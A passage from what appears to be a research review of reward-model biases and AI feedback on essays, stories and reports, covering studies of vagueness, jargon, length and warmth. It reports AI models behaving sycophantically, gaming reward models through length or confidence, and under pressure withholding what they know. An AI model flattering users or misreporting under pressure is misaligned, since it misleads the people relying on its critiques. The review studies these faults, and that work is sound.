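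The vague answers resemble critique B. GPT-4o had instructions to touch on many aspects so that the answer sounded comprehensive, without giving enough detail about any of them. For the specific version, it had to pick the most relevant aspect and discuss it in more depth at about the same length. One question was how researchers had studied programs that generate clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed particular kinds of language model and how to train them, while the vague one listed headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges". Most of the humans chose the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

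Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, disagreed with that majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with being preferred, on a scale from −1 to +1. On average, people mildly disliked answers with more of these features (−0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36).

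The average covers large differences between features. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. On list formatting, the models' choices differed from people's only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too.

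For sycophancy, however, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, though they disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs. Three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These results suggest that the source of the preference data affects which features of critique B a reward model favors. A reward model trained mainly on human choices may exaggerate the appeal of B's vagueness more than the appeal of its praise. If developers use another language model to make the choices, as Lan and colleagues did with GPT-4, the praise may also gain an extra advantage.

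The vagueness result calls for some caution because the three people who judged those pairs were researchers on the project and knew what they were testing. Using experts made sense, since the questions were too technical for ordinary raters. But raters without that expertise might have liked the vague answers more. In that case, the reward models' scores would be close to ordinary raters' judgments but still far from what an expert wants.

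Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the exaggeration in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the jargon-heavy answer only 20.9% of the time. One plausible reason for the gap is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with other qualities, such as expertise. Raters may have been rewarding the expertise, while the reward model learned to favor the jargon. Vagueness might spread in a related way, because vague statements are harder to prove wrong and so raters penalize them less often.

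Newer reward models have different faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking. They gave each model an incorrect and a correct solution to a school maths problem, and varied the length of the correct one. The oldest model favoured long solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

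The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in picking it over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, it chose the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

In the invented example, a reward model that penalises length might give it a weight of −0.6. Critique B's score would drop to 0.4, and A would win about 65% of the time. But the same penalty would lower the score of a thorough critique that explains six faults. It would also lower the score of a critique that raises a tentative suspicion that the comparison group sat a harder test, which might then lose to a confident false accusation.

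No published test appears to directly compare how reward models score blunt, specific critiques and warm, vague ones. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which tests whether reward models can adapt to a reader's stated preferences, includes readers who want a "warm, friendly" and encouraging tone. *RATE* comes closer, with film reviews that a language model rewrote to be more positive or more negative. In one example, the negative version scored 0.090 and the positive version 0.113.

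But the rewriting changed the criticism along with the tone. "A jumble of subplots and peculiar characters" in the negative review became "a rich tapestry of subplots and intriguing characters" in the positive version. This turned a complaint into a compliment, so the difference in score can't show how much the reward model valued a friendly manner. A direct test would need four critiques of the same report (blunt and specific, warm and specific, blunt and vague, warm and vague), all of similar length. Comparing the scores of the two specific critiques would measure the effect of warmth, and comparing specific with vague critiques would measure the effect of substance.

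### Correcting the score

An obvious remedy is to penalize whatever the reward model scores too highly. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. The same calculation for critique B's warmth gives a penalty of 0.6, equal to B's lead over A. With that penalty, the model would keep writing each critique half the time. The penalty only prevents the problem from growing, and it requires a reliable detector of the unwanted quality. Shapira and colleagues proved their result mathematically but didn't train a model with it.

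Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models. They took pairs of answers from the original data, had GPT-4o add one of the five features to the answer that raters had rejected, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. After training on enough rejected answers full of jargon, a reward model should stop treating jargon as a sign of quality. Retraining with 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark.

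Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and for sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy), although with 100 pairs per feature these increases could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, because the reward models had not been over-rewarding either feature. This remains the most promising correction for critiques because it deals with vagueness directly, though nearly a third of the judgements still differed from people's.

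Other methods intervene when the reward model calculates a score, without changing its training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identified the neurons whose activity most closely tracked five features of style, such as length, bold text and exclamation marks. They then held those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their typical values so that these features would have less effect on the score.

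The benefits were small. Overall accuracy on one benchmark rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for one reward model and from 86.68% to 86.80% for another. A simple length penalty had a much larger effect on the second model. It raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, but lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% where the better answer was longer. Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of such a trade-off as an advantage of their method, but with this reward model, the trade-off may be absent partly because the method changed so little.

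*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last step of the reward model, which turns its internal activity into a single score. It learns a separate edit for each of several features, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For a new set of answers, it finds which features influence the scores most and applies the matching edits, without knowing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks.

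The 18-point gain only raised the average from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve, on pairs chosen because style pointed towards the wrong answer. The edited reward did help when Liu and colleagues used it to train two small models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, averaged 331 words per answer after training on the original reward and 285 after training on the edited one. Another model also rated its answers as less sycophantic, and their quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Quality stayed about the same for the other trained model.

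Neither method corrects for vagueness, probably because it is harder to measure than the number of exclamation marks. A reward model might stop scoring length, bold text and flattery too highly and still score "strengthening the methodology" above a sentence about the harder test.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can also push the model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length, at three strengths including zero. As the penalty grew, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused both changes.

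Dropping hedges earns reward in two ways, because it shortens the answer and because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The multiple-choice score didn't change, so a developer who checked only that score and length would have concluded that the training had worked. A critic under the same pressure could cut its "perhaps" and its supporting evidence, leaving a short accusation that sounds more certain than it should.

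Length is also tied to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies to Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and posts. Disagreement takes longer to explain, so a penalty on length could favour agreement. In their training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically detectable effect on sycophancy.

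Sycophancy is harder to remove on its own than length bias. Fein and colleagues tried to erase several biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished, for instance, long answers from short ones, and subtracting it. This worked reasonably well for length and for the dislike of uncertainty. For sycophancy, the method couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as reducing agreement with users who were right. Praise in a critique presents a similar difficulty, because some reports deserve it.

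Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can show whether the correction worked. They constructed four cases that differ only in the model at the start of training. Every measurement on the fixed answers is the same in all four, even for a tester who knows each answer's true quality. Yet training on the corrected score leads to improvement without a new bias in one case, improvement with a new bias in another, a new bias without improvement in the third, and harm in the last. This can happen because the trained models write answers that weren't in the test, and the correction may work differently on those.

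A survey of 30 published corrections found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. To get that evidence, a developer has to use the corrected reward model to train a model or select its answers, then measure the quality of the outputs and any biases other than the one corrected. For an AI critic, this would mean training it on the corrected score and counting how many planted faults it still finds.

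## Whether changing the tone changes the content

A person can easily add thanks to a critique without weakening its criticism. A language model may not separate tone from content as well, because each word it writes depends on the words before it, and in human writing a gentle tone often goes with a gentle verdict. Making a model warmer may therefore also remove some of its criticisms.

### Training models to be warmer

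Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o) to sound warmer. For training data, they took 1,617 conversations that people had shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 chatbot replies to be more empathetic, informal and validating. They told it to preserve the replies' exact meaning and factual accuracy. To measure warmth, they compared how probable a text would be after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The examiner said". The models' replies became much warmer over two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

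The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and disinformation. Warmth training raised the error rate on these tests by 4.9 percentage points (trivia) to 8.6 points (medical knowledge). The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the average in the results is 7.4.

The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals also depended on what users said. It grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question. When users suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and it was 12.1 points higher when users also made an emotional remark. An author might easily supply both cues by writing, "I've had an awful week, but I think the comparison is fair."

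Warm replies were also shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and maths, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the effect.

To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done the same harm, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

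The questions were factual and did not ask for criticism. The experiment also depends on GPT-4o having changed only the tone of the messages, and the researchers compared just 50 rewrites with the originals. If some rewrites softened a correction, the models were trained on changed content as well as a warmer tone.

### A dispute over the cause

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier experiment lacked the most important control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone varied with the subject.

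Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, by 6.3 and 5.9 points respectively, on average across the three models and the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the drop came from a mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short factual tests.

This is a serious objection, but it may apply mainly to small models. Ibrahim's smallest model, Llama 8B, was the only one that clearly lost general knowledge, and the cold control didn't include it, only three much larger models. But training on direct, concise answers might improve accuracy and so hide damage from the conversations themselves. As far as these two papers show, nobody has run the neutral control on the larger models with Ibrahim's original data.

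In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues reduced the mismatch by training on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version of the examples was warm throughout, while the other was direct for maths, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Warmth now did little harm to factual recall but more to honesty. The table gives scores on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise indicates it believes.

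| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

After warm training, the models still knew roughly as much but were less likely to say what they knew under pressure. This may be the most relevant result for criticism in either paper, because it resembles a critic noticing a fault and not mentioning it. The evidence isn't consistent, though, because in the first experiment all three models scored higher for honesty after training on warm replies than on unaltered ones. The "firm" examples may also have taught the models to disagree, which would be a change of content as well as tone.

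Shi and colleagues also tried changing only the instructions. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything cut its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. A critic could likewise be told to be kind about the student's effort and plain about the harder test.

*Emergent sycophancy*, an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, did include a neutral control. It trained models on 2,500 user questions with ordinary, warm or cold replies, then tested them in scripted conversations with a user who grows increasingly delusional. The warm model went along with the delusions more than the neutral one did, and the cold model went along with them less. However, there were only nine scripts, and the author found that the models' transcripts often felt more alike than different.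 The author also had trouble reproducing Ibrahim's measure of sycophancy without the original code or data. In the attempt, a user's wrong suggestion improved about as many answers as it spoiled.

One version of the training data avoided the problem of rewrites that alter content by leaving every reply unchanged and putting a compliment in front of most of them. The resulting model seemed only slightly worse than the neutral one. The effect was stronger when the author skipped the training and told a model to add compliments. The author suggests that the trained model had learned to give a compliment and then answer as if it hadn't, whereas the instruction influenced the whole reply. If that is right, most of the harm comes from what the model writes to match a compliment like "Thank you for sharing this thoughtful report", not from the compliment itself.

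### Telling a critic to be harsh

Murthy and colleagues found that instructions can change a model's phrasing. Harsher phrasing might strengthen criticism if warmth can weaken it, but a harsh critic of the tutoring report still has to find the fault.

For *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a post on a University of Idaho site, Overton had the model GPT-OSS 120B grade explanations by four models on nine criteria, such as coherence and factuality, each out of 5. When he added three lines telling the judge to be "harsh but fair", the average mark fell by between 0.15 and 0.25 points, depending on which model had written the explanations, and the marks became more spread out. Overton takes the wider spread as a sign that the harsh judge was making finer distinctions.

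The harsher prompt may have led the judge to find real faults, or it may have led it to take off marks at random. The judge's marks for the coherence of its own model's explanations fell most, from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other models lost about half a point or less. Nobody checked whether those explanations were really less coherent. The milder prompt had already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the comparison was between two demanding instructions, with no neutral one.

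Lower marks can't settle the question because a critic can produce them by finding more faults or by inventing more. A proper test needs flawed works and sound ones. Let $h$ be the share of flawed works in which the critic names the real fault, and $f$ the share of sound works in which it invents one. With 0 for the ordinary instruction and 1 for the harsh one, the harsh instruction helps if

$$(h_1-h_0)-(f_1-f_0)>0$$

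Suppose there are 200 tutoring reports. In 100 of them, the comparison group sat a harder test than the tutored group, and in the other 100 both groups sat the same test.

| Critic | Real faults found | Faults invented | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | |
| Harsh, objects more often at random | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 12 − 18 = −6 |
| Harsh, reads more carefully | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 20 − 5 = +15 |

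The random critic objects to a fifth of the reports it had passed. It catches 12 more real faults, which would look like progress in a test that used only flawed reports. The two harsh critics object to 80 and 75 reports, so their average marks might be almost the same.

The formula gives equal weight to flawed and sound reports, but the two may not be equally common in practice. If only one report in ten had the fault, then among 1,000 reports the careful critic would find 20 more real faults and report 45 more false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily authors can dismiss a false accusation.

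Students may have to dismiss many of an AI critic's objections, because trusting a poor critic can do more harm than ignoring it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* describes a weak reviewer model that rejected 18 correct answers. The model that wrote them changed only three, all to wrong answers. If it had acted on every rejection, its accuracy would have fallen below what it achieved with no review.

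### What controlled tests have counted

Exam marking comes closest to a direct test of harsh wording, because a model's marks can be compared with a reference mark. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), models marked computer-science exams under neutral, strict, lenient, rigorous and exacting instructions. The "strict" instruction appears to have made GLM-4 32B much less accurate, raising its average error from about 2.9 points to 9.7, almost entirely because the marks were too low. "Rigorous" left the error at about 2.7. A person might use the two words interchangeably, but the model seems to have treated "strict" as an instruction to take marks off and "rigorous" as an instruction to mark carefully. Gemma 3 27B also marked far too low when told to be strict.

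The wording of the instruction affects a judge's verdict less when the judge can compare an answer with the correct one. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models an answer key and asked them to judge other models' solutions. Six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, changed the best judges' accuracy by no more than 0.55%. Accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms together, so a persona could still have slightly increased one and reduced the other without changing that figure much.

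Other studies changed the critic's task without changing its tone. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 55 conference papers containing 145 planted errors. With an ordinary prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors. With instructions to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and claims about figures against the images, they found 22.2%. None of these studies has shown as large an improvement from harsh wording, though the models still missed 78% of the errors.

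The planted errors were mostly the kind of contradiction the instruction described, so the models had a hint about where to look. A critic of the tutoring report would get the same help only if someone thought to tell it to check whether both groups took the same test. Alharbi's comparison also doesn't count false criticisms.

Asking a model for more than a verdict can make false criticisms more common, even when the prompt doesn't ask for harshness. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on programs known to be correct. They wrongly rejected 10.6% when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to supply a fix as well. A request for a fix may suggest that the code needs one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also warns that more elaborate prompts can make models over-criticise correct code.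 This is a problem because explanations and fixes are much of what makes a critique useful.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared an ordinary prompt with a more structured one on clean copies of scientific papers. On machine-learning papers, the structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false criticisms from 12 to 9. But it also reduced total criticisms from 131 to 69, mostly by removing general remarks that were rarely wrong, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. An author would have received fewer false criticisms but would have had slightly less reason to trust any given criticism. On astrophysics papers, the same prompt lowered GPT-5.5's false share and raised Claude's.

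A better instruction might ask for closer scrutiny and explicitly rule out lowering scores just to seem critical. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) uses such a prompt for its "critical" reviewer, which must examine assumptions, methods and missing evidence but "must NOT mechanically downshift scores". Its "constructive" reviewer presents weaknesses as opportunities for improvement but must still disclose serious problems. Both prompts are meant to keep the substance the same while the tone changes, although a model may not follow the instructions on substance and tone equally well.

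### Adding the warmth afterwards

Another way to protect the substance is to finish the criticism first and add the kindness separately. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 137 people who each wrote a cover letter for a job in social media. A few days later, everyone received 150 to 200 words of criticism and revised the letter. About half also received a positive summary of about 50 words after the criticism, which was left unchanged. Although the study was about human peer review, GPT-4 wrote the criticism as well as the summary. Because the model tended to be positive, the researchers had to tell it to be strict and use a harsh tone.

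People who got the summary felt better about the feedback, rating it 4.74 on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), compared with 3.92 for the others. They also thought it was fairer (6.17 compared with 5.45) and felt more capable while revising. They didn't find it more useful, and their confidence in their writing fell about as much as everyone else's.

Two raters who didn't know the study's purpose found no detectable difference in the quality of the letters, although the people with the summary believed they had put in more effort and done better work. So the added warmth made the criticism easier to accept without measurably helping or harming the result. A study of this size could have missed a small effect in either direction.

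Yang and colleagues randomly told people that their letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5. Those given the low score changed more of their text, whether or not they saw a summary, but their revisions were no better. A frank mark may get an author to put in more effort, but it doesn't identify what needs work.

Some participants objected to the tone. One "completely ignored the rudest parts", and another felt attacked and changed only a few things. Harsh wording can therefore lead people to ignore valid criticism, even if the average results don't show it.

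The study's example also shows why the original criticism needs to stay. In the harsh version, one applicant's crucial weakness was a lack of direct experience creating social media content. The positive summary for the same applicant read, "Don't forget to detail your experience with social media platforms". It presented a missing qualification as a detail left out of the application, much like the harder test in critique B. This applicant could still read the original criticism above the summary.

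## Tests on feedback for stories and essays

A critic that had learned only the manner of criticism would give much the same feedback on every piece of work. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models for this in *Help Me Write a Story*. They damaged short stories in known ways and asked the models for feedback.

The StoryFeedback dataset contains 326 short stories and fables, three damaged copies of each, and about 83,000 critiques of these 1,304 stories. One copy has two neighbouring sentences swapped, and another has a sentence deleted. For the third, a program translated the story into German and back ten times. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photograph. The original continues "They obliged", but the translated copy has "You hesitated".

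Three people judged each of 1,920 critiques. Each judge wrote their own feedback on the story before seeing the model's, which encouraged them to read the story closely. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for the two strongest models.

| Question | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feedback specific to this story? | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Are its suggestions correct? | 0.79 | 0.83 |
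| Would it fix the story's biggest fault? | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Does it address the planted damage? | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The feedback was rarely generic, and most of its suggestions were sound, but the sound ones often dealt with smaller faults rather than the most important ones. A specific comment can also be wrong and overlook a real fault. In one fable, a bat escapes from a lynx "once again", although the text never describes a first escape. The model's only comment was that the lynx contradicts itself about its prey. That comment is specific to the story, but it overlooks the missing first escape, and it is wrong because the fable has two lynxes.

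The score for the biggest fault doesn't measure whether a critique gave that fault any prominence, because a critique got full credit if any of its points would fix the fault, even the last point in a long list. A critique also got zero when the rater saw no big fault in the story, which lowers the score on good stories.

The score also leaves out critiques that only called the story perfect, about a fifth of GPT-4's total. If all of those counted as misses, GPT-4's score would fall to about 0.61, below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.67. Counting them all as misses would be too harsh, since some of the stories were fine, but GPT-4's lead depends partly on how often its critiques contained no criticism.

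Some kinds of damage were easier to notice than others. The eight models' average score for addressing the damage was 0.58 for translated stories, 0.37 for stories with a missing sentence and 0.38 for stories with two sentences swapped. A reader can spot an odd phrase like "You hesitated" on its own, but has to follow the events to notice that one is missing. Some deletions may also have done little harm, since human raters agreed 42% of the time when a model called a story with a missing sentence perfect.

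### When to say that nothing is wrong

Every prompt included an instruction to write "The text is perfect as-is" if the model found no problems. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that gave this verdict at random would be right about 25% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right most often, at 52%. GPT-4 was right 40% of the time, and the two oldest models did no better than chance.

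The two strongest models reached those figures in different ways. Out of 100 stories, GPT-4 would call about 25 perfect, of which 15 were damaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro would call only about seven perfect, of which roughly half were damaged. It called fewer damaged stories perfect than GPT-4 did, but it also criticized most of the undamaged ones. An author could learn little about whether a story had a serious problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro's criticism or GPT-4's approval.

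Human judgement is also not very reliable here, because raters barely agreed on whether a story that a model had called perfect needed changes (agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The count of damaged stories is more reliable because it doesn't depend on taste.

Rashkin and colleagues also compared four prompts. The one that seemed most direct, "There is one problem in this text. Can you find it?", was the least successful.

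| Request | Suggestions correct | Biggest fault addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one problem | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| One sentence on the most important problem | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| A bulleted list | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| A bulleted list, with kinds of fault to consider | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The lists had an advantage, because a critique with six points has six chances to include the biggest fault. That can't explain why the first request did worse than the second, since both asked for a single sentence. Calling the task a puzzle may have encouraged the models to look for a trick. Given the puzzle request without examples, GPT-3.5 called 85% of the stories perfect, while Gemini 1.5 Flash called almost none perfect.

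Giving the models two examples of good feedback didn't help overall. Their specificity scores fell from 0.85 to 0.80, and they tended to repeat the examples' wording whatever the story was about. This is the problem with imitation on a small scale, and it occurred even though the models had only read the examples, not trained on them.

The raters' own feedback was more often about spelling, grammar and coherence, or reported no problem. The models' feedback was more often about style and material to add or remove. Feedback from some models described fables as unrealistic because the animals talked.

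The GPT feedback dates from May 2024 and the Gemini feedback from December 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the two list prompts to train critics, but those critics were built from small 2024 models. In medicine, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a language model found a planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. A flaw in a medical prediction formula is easier to test for than a gap in a story, so this result shows only that language models don't always prioritize problems poorly.

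The story experiment also didn't rate tone. It can show that critiques missed important faults, but not that friendliness was the reason.

### Instructors and models on the same essays

*FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) did rate tone. In the study, 14 trained writing instructors commented on 69 argumentative essays by American students in their final year of school. Four models commented on the same essays under the same instructions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two open models, Qwen3-Next 80B and Llama 3.3 70B. Two other instructors then rated 105 of the comments on scales from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, giving 1,430 ratings in total.

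The table shows the results for comments on particular sentences. Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.

| Quality | Instructors | Models | Models' lead | Lead at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.96 | 3.80 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Actionability | 2.21 | 3.61 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of content | 3.71 | 4.35 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 2.85 | 3.42 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
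| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.35 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of location | 4.19 | 4.38 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

The models' comments were more specific than the instructors' and gave students more to act on, but were slightly less warm, which is nearly the opposite of critique B. In comments on the essay as a whole, the instructors led by more on tone (3.95 to 3.20), but the models' comments were again much more specific. These results are evidence against the view that AI feedback is always pleasant and empty.

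Part of the explanation is length. Across the whole dataset, the models' comments averaged 87 words and the instructors' 38. To estimate how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings for each quality:

$$D=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{length}}\cdot\text{words}+\varepsilon$$

$D$ is the rating, $\beta_0$ is the predicted rating for a comment with no words, $\beta_{\text{length}}$ is the change in rating for each additional word, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the rating that length doesn't explain. For specificity, each word added 0.033 points, and length accounted for 75% of the variation in ratings. The last column of the table estimates the lead if everyone had written comments of about 64 words. The specificity lead shrinks by about three quarters.

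The raters often said they gave a comment a high mark because it was comprehensive. But their instructions told them not to let length affect their specificity ratings, and to rate vague feedback as poor even when it was long. They may have rewarded length itself, as some reward models do. Or the longer comments may have had more substance, since it takes words to explain what is wrong, why it matters and how to fix it. The ratings don't show which explanation is right.

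The adjustment may also go too far, because the formula has no term for whether a person or a model wrote the comment. The models wrote more, so if their comments were also better for reasons unrelated to length, the formula would count some of that advantage as an effect of length. Their true lead could therefore be larger than the last column shows.

Even so, length is a poor guide to how specific any single critique is. Critique B is 65 words longer than critique A, so the fitted line would predict that its specificity rating is about two points higher. A rater who knew the comparison group had sat a harder test would see that the prediction was wrong.

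The study provides less evidence about how well models prioritize faults. Instructors and models each ranked their three most urgent comments, but the essays had no planted faults, so there was no answer key. When two critics ranked comments on overlapping passages, they gave those comments the same rank only 38.5% of the time. Instructors also often disagreed with each other. Their comments overlapped in 17% of pairs, compared with 18% for an instructor and a model. A model that disagrees with an instructor therefore hasn't necessarily missed the main fault.

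The models were less selective, however. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on more than 80% of the average essay, while instructors commented on 43%. A student who gets comments on nearly every sentence depends heavily on the ranking to know where to start.

The models' comments also scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula, at the level of a university student, while the instructors' comments scored at about the level of an American eighth-grader. The two raters still found the models' comments clearer. The raters were university instructors estimating what a school student would understand, and no students took part.

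The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five essays and two raters, whose agreement was fair (0.36). But *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) gives the same general impression in a simpler task. It compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 short answers explaining what a piece of code does. The model's feedback was better on average, although one teaching assistant often wrote the best feedback.

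Chen and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Steiss and colleagues, in which experienced educators did better than GPT-3.5 at prioritizing the essential features of 200 essays. The educators also did better on three other qualities, including accuracy and a supportive tone, but the differences were modest. The evidence that teachers are better at finding what matters most in an essay comes mainly from tests of models that are now obsolete, but there is no equally direct evidence that newer models have caught up.

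### What models correct when they can choose

The instructions in *FOXGLOVE* set three goals for each essay, such as improving its evidence, and told everyone to ignore grammar and spelling. When models have more freedom, they seem to suggest mostly small repairs.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 61 experienced American teachers, who had written 3,021 comments on 448 school essays. The prompt asked the models for comments that would help the student revise, but did not specify which kinds of fault to look for.

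| Share of comments that | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a straightforward fix | 48% | 73% |
| Ask for more detail or explanation | 18% | 28% |
| Supply the correction | 25% | 56% |
| Give a command | 47% | 73% |

The models asked students to connect ideas, work out what their evidence implied, or judge whether an argument succeeded less often than teachers did. A teacher commenting on an essay about censorship pointed out that one sentence undercut the student's argument about readers' ages. All nine comments sampled from Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same essay corrected spelling, an apostrophe or a confused word, although three also asked for a more formal, precise or persuasive style.

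These comments are specific and don't flatter the writer. "The correct spelling is 'separate'" identifies a fault and corrects it, so it would do well on most measures of substance. But such comments put minor faults ahead of serious ones, so a student could accept every correction and still hand in an essay with a contradictory argument.

In Tan and colleagues' accuracy check, 100% of the comments by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted as accurate, compared with 89% of the teachers'. But a correct remark about an apostrophe counts as accurate whatever else the feedback omits. Language models also did most of the judging, and they sometimes rejected valid comments by teachers, including some about contradictions that were visible only in the full essay. Chen and colleagues found a related bias in o1, which rated its own feedback more highly than human experts did.

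Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the teachers' comments. This comes close to a direct test of whether imitation copies the tone of criticism and loses its content. The models exaggerated the teachers' habits. Praise appeared in 27% of the models' comments, compared with 22% of the teachers', and questions in 41.5%, compared with 27%. The models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers, and relied on stock lines such as "Great start!" and "Why is this relevant?"

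Accuracy fell at the same time, from 88% to 75% for Llama and from 82% to 75% for Qwen. The models had learned that teachers ask whether a point is relevant, but not when the question is worth asking. They copied stock criticism as well as stock praise, so they didn't simply become nicer. Criticism rose to 29% of their comments, compared with 19% of the teachers'.

In the programming course, imitation made small models more accurate, but their input included a corrected version of each program. The essay models had only the essay and the assignment, and the teachers' comments covered many more kinds of fault. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast supports the idea that models learn content from imitation more easily when their input already reveals the fault.

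The researchers also tried preference training, labeling each teacher's comment as the better answer and a model's comment as the worse one. The training loss collapsed almost immediately because the styles differed so much that the models could tell the comments apart without judging their content. Such preference data may therefore teach a critic to sound like a teacher even when every teacher's comment is excellent.

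### Examples for the praise

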